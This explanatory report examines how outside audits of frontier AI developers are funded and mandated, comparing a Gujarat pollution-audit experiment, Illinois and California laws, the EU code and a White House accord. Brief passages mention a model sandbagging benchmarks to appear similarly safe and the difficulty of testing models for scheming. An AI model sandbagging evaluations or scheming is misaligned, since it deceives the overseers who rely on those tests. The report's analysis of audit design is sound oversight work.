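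Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from giving the same firms a financial reason to report truthfully, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

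The plants then cut their pollution by 28%, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that supported the work. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

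Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package and can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible for it at the same time. The researchers doubt higher pay would have achieved much by itself, since auditors could have just kept the money. Random assignment without a fixed price might have failed too, if plants had paid too little to cover the measurements.

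In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide. Software now picks the auditor, and each plant pays a fixed fee. This system is closer to what Koivula and Tlaie propose than the experiment was, because the experiment's researchers raised the money for its pool themselves.

### What may not carry over to AI

A pollution reading has a unit and a legal limit, and a second technician with the same equipment should get a similar number. Some capability tests come close to this. For example, a second firm could rerun one in five of Irregular's cyber tests on the same checkpoint with the same token budget. Results vary from run to run, so the comparison would have to allow for chance. If the first firm reported 30 successes in 100 runs, a second result of 34 would be no cause for concern, but 60 would need an explanation.

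Deception research offers no such check, because two competent teams could build different scenarios and honestly disagree about whether a model schemes. A bonus for matching the second team's verdict would reward evaluators for using the same methods as everyone else, when an unusual method may be what catches a new kind of deception. Interpretability has a similar problem, since two teams can extract different features from the same model without either being wrong. A fund could still pay for both kinds of work, but it would have to judge quality by reading the research, as a scientific grantmaker does.

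Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. For tests of scheming there may be only a handful of credible teams, and some would have to stand aside because they had helped train the model or were partly owned by a rival developer. Switching teams every year would waste much of what they learn about a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complicated settings such as financial auditing, and these longer assignments would suit AI developers too.

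Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, powers that a voluntary fund would lack. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the study. Even so, around three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, though some of these had closed or were exempt. In most countries, a frontier developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could refuse to hand over the model and face no penalty.

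The gains might be smaller for AI evaluation, because Gujarat's auditors were inventing readings and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do anything similar. Pressure from a developer is more likely to lead to a narrow scope, a short deadline or a softened summary. A flat fee from a pool would not give SecureBio more than four days with Astra. The fund would also need to negotiate access, time and publication rights for everyone it pays, which it could probably do better than a small evaluator on its own.

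Cyber and biology tests would be a natural place to try this, since several organisations can run them and a rerun would give the fund useful information. The developers could start without waiting for a law. But any of them could leave and stop contributing after a bad report, so the evaluators would still have some reason to fear their largest funders.

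## Laws and accords that call for outside audits

A law can require developers to accept outside audits. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that evaluators will stay weak until the law mandates outside evaluation and sets rules on how extensive it must be. A company that has to buy an audit every year can't stop after a harsh report, but it may be able to hire a more lenient auditor next time. The value of a mandate therefore depends heavily on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can see and who reads the results.

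### Illinois: an audit of the company's own rules

Illinois has gone further than any other American state on outside audits. On 7 July 2026 its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) traces many of the act's core duties to earlier laws in California and New York, but Illinois added the audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists it first among the features that distinguish Illinois from those two states, so New York's RAISE Act, even as amended, doesn't oblige a developer to hire an auditor.

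Developers must hire an outside auditor every year if they have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor checks whether the company has followed the Act's rules on safety frameworks. Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it measures and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. It must also follow the framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses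 the company's internal controls.

An auditor could do all of this without testing a model. The Act lists the topics a framework must cover, but each company sets its own thresholds for danger, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. It can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The audit doesn't cover reports of serious incidents, which fall under a different section of the Act. Checking whether a company keeps its promises is still useful, and none of OpenAI's four agreements with outside assessors includes it.

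The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of any documents the company published under the Act. The company may restrict note-taking, impose confidentiality and require the auditor to read them on its premises.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state's attorney general also receives a redacted copy. Under Anthropic's October terms, METR can tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The Illinois Act gives auditors no such right, and a confidentiality agreement might prevent them from commenting.

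The developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the findings. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other, a phrase the Act does not define. Accenture could audit Anthropic if the phrase means only shares, but probably not if it includes income from a joint business.

A company that skips the audit, or breaks its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity would probably deter it more than the fine.

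### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California enacted two laws on auditors in September 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These organizations may charge market rates but may not accept fees that depend on their findings. No developer has to hire one, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

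The bill originally gave developers a much stronger reason to seek outside audits. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave civil immunity for harms caused by AI that a designated private body had certified. This would have created plenty of demand, but mostly for certificates, and developers who wanted immunity would have had an incentive to look for the easiest certifier. Under the final law, an audit serves only as relevant evidence if somebody sues over a harm.

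The software industry group BSA called the scheme premature because California has no general requirement for private companies to have their AI audited. However, California's criteria are due the day the Illinois audit requirement takes effect, and being designated by California could help an auditor win business from a developer that needs an Illinois audit.

The other law, AB 1405, is stricter. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without joining a public register. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Irregular's hacking tests and Apollo's scheming tests would probably fall outside this definition when a developer orders them only to learn about a model.

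Registered auditors must turn down work if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Registered auditors also may not audit their own work, so a company like Goodfire could not audit a safeguard it had helped to build.

The rules on changing jobs are weaker. Anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months can't work on the audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans job-seeking only during the audit, so an auditor could apply to the company as soon as it ends.

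The auditor gives its report to the client, and the law does not require publication. The report must describe any important gaps in the auditor's access, so the client's board, at least, can judge how reliable the conclusions are. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their profession's standards. This favours accounting firms, which have long experience of checking internal controls but few specialists in deceptive models. Illinois also accepts auditors with experience of "employing or contracting with" technical experts, so an accounting firm could sign the audit and hire a smaller group for the technical work. Brundage and colleagues support such partnerships when no single organisation has all the necessary skills.

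### Europe: outside testing, with two exceptions

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must have independent external evaluators test these models unless one of two exceptions applies.

A signatory can skip outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code. The criteria include comparable benchmark performance. This saves evaluators from repeating work on minor updates, but a more capable model could appear similar to its predecessor by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on the benchmarks.

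The other exception is for a signatory that can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The field has a few dozen organisations, so this may happen often, especially if the developer starts looking late. Stricter independence standards would reduce the number of qualified evaluators and so make the exception easier to use. Illinois has no such exception, so a large developer there has to find an evaluator.

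According to the think tank interface, outside assessment was arguably the most contentious measure while the code was being drafted, and industry opposition was growing. Developers don't have to sign the code. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by other suitable means. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. They include requesting information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls, which would cost a developer far more than any fine in Illinois.

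### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, NPR reported. That wording could cover anything from a week's review to a permanent team. Because the accord is voluntary, a signatory that hired nobody would break a public promise without breaking the law.

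| | Illinois | California | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an outsider? | Large frontier developers | Nobody | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, with two exceptions | Six companies, voluntarily |
| What does the outsider check? | Compliance with the Act's framework and reporting rules | Controls needed to comply with state law | The model | Safety practices |
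| Who can do it? | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer, or the reverse | Registered auditors from 2029 | A qualified independent evaluator | An external auditor or evaluator |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary | Agreed with the client | "Appropriate" access, usually for at least 20 business days | Agreed with the company |
| Who pays? | The developer | Normally the client | Presumably the developer, which appoints the evaluator | Presumably the company |
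| Who sees the findings? | The public and the state, with redactions | The client | The Commission can request them | The company decides |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The auditor can lose its registration | The Commission can enforce the AI Act, including by recall | None |

### How much an audit takes on trust

Two audits that both report no problems can deserve very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to rate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion. These are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator can use.

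At lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor examines the whole organisation and relies less on unverified claims, such as a developer's claim that it monitors every use its staff make of an unreleased model.

| Level | What the auditor might do | What it would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
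| AAL-1 | Test the monitoring software on the system it was given | The company's account of where the software runs |
| AAL-2 | Read internal records and interview staff | That the records are complete and the staff are candid |
| AAL-3 | Compare those records with an independently checked account of the company's computing power | That nobody has carefully falsified both |
| AAL-4 | Gather enough evidence to rule out any deception that would change the conclusion | Little that matters to the conclusion |

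The examples in the table are illustrative, but the order follows the proposal. AAL-1 represents current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Several of the paper's contributors work for groups that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. This could bias the proposal towards audits, although the scale makes clear how little an audit proves.

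As an example of an Illinois audit, suppose a developer's framework says that any model that completes more than half of a set of hacking tasks may run inside the company only under live monitoring. A new model completes 58%. The auditor asks for the test report and a list of internal tools that use the model, then finds that two of the nine tools had no monitoring for six weeks. The auditor must report this as a deviation, explain the company's reasons and include any recommendations for improvement. The attorney general could then seek a penalty.

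This looks much like AAL-2. The auditor used confidential records and examined the company's procedures instead of a single model. But it trusted both the company's list of nine tools and the score. If the company had used a smaller token budget and measured 45%, its monitoring rule would not have applied, and the auditor might have reported full compliance.

The Act entitles the auditor to "materials" but does not expressly mention querying a model or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that both are reasonably necessary, and the company could disagree. Without that access, an Illinois audit could approach AAL-2 on the company's procedures but fall below AAL-1 on the model.

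Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its software can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to treat it as expired when those conditions change. They would combine periodic audits with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents. The Illinois Act requires only the yearly report, so a developer could release several models between reports.

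### Arthur Andersen and the reforms since

A legal duty to buy an audit does not guarantee an honest one. Publicly traded American companies have had to buy audits since the 1930s, and Enron complied by hiring Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms. Andersen had a reputation to protect, but it approved misleading accounts for Enron, which also paid it for consulting. Enron collapsed in 2001 and Andersen collapsed the following year.

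Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which still had clients pay their auditors but changed much of the rest of their relationship. The table compares the act's main reforms with the new state laws on AI.

| Reform of financial auditing | Illinois | California's AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors can't sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit | Bans a "financial interest", without defining it | Bans business ties that would reasonably impair independence, and audits of one's own work |
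| Independent directors hire the auditor, instead of managers | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| The lead partner on an audit must change after five years | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Audit staff must wait a year before taking certain senior jobs at the client | No equivalent | Bans seeking a job only during the audit |
| A public board inspects and disciplines auditors | No equivalent | A state agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors |

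California has copied more of these reforms than Illinois has, but of the two states, only Illinois requires audits. Under Illinois law, a developer's managers can choose the auditor each year, which gives an auditor that wants to be rehired a reason to please them. Legislators could partly fix this at little expense by having independent directors choose the auditor or by making each appointment last several years. They could also have auditors paid from a pooled fund rather than directly by the developer.

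To prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Sarbanes-Oxley created. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

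Such a body could greatly improve audits like those in Illinois. Its inspectors could reopen a past audit and check whether the auditor had examined the records it cited or left an awkward finding out of its report. AB 1405 would help because it requires auditors to keep their supporting documents for ten years. Inspectors would have more trouble judging deception research because, unlike financial auditing, it has no detailed rules specifying how many scenarios a test for scheming should contain or what they should look like.

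Federal rules might eventually replace those in Illinois. The state will let a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if the federal document requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The White House accord would not qualify in its present form because it imposes no requirements.

### Researchers without a contract

The laws concern hired auditors. Other outside researchers can test a released model without access to its internals, but they may break the company's terms of service. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer researchers acting in good faith a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to close their accounts.

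A company might sue researchers under American laws against computer hacking or bypassing copyright protections. In its dispute with *The New York Times*, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Losing an account could be just as damaging to a researcher who needs the same model for other work.

The researchers would have to follow the company's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, so the promises would not protect someone who published a dangerous flaw without first telling the company. Telling researchers from attackers is harder, since both may spend long periods trying to make a model misbehave. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent third parties could help review applications for access and claims of unfair suspension.

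After seeing an early draft, OpenAI widened its legal protection to include research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research. The developer Cohere allowed adversarial testing but made no explicit legal promise. Almost two years later, Brundage and colleagues were still asking developers and lawmakers for safe harbours for researchers who follow established good practice. From 1 January 2027, the Illinois Act will protect developers' employees who report dangers. California's AB 1405 will protect auditors' employees who report misconduct. Neither law will protect an unpaid outsider who tests a model.

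A safe harbour would let such researchers check whether a released model behaves as its developer claims, and publish the results without worrying about losing future contracts. It would not give them access to unreleased models or internal records.
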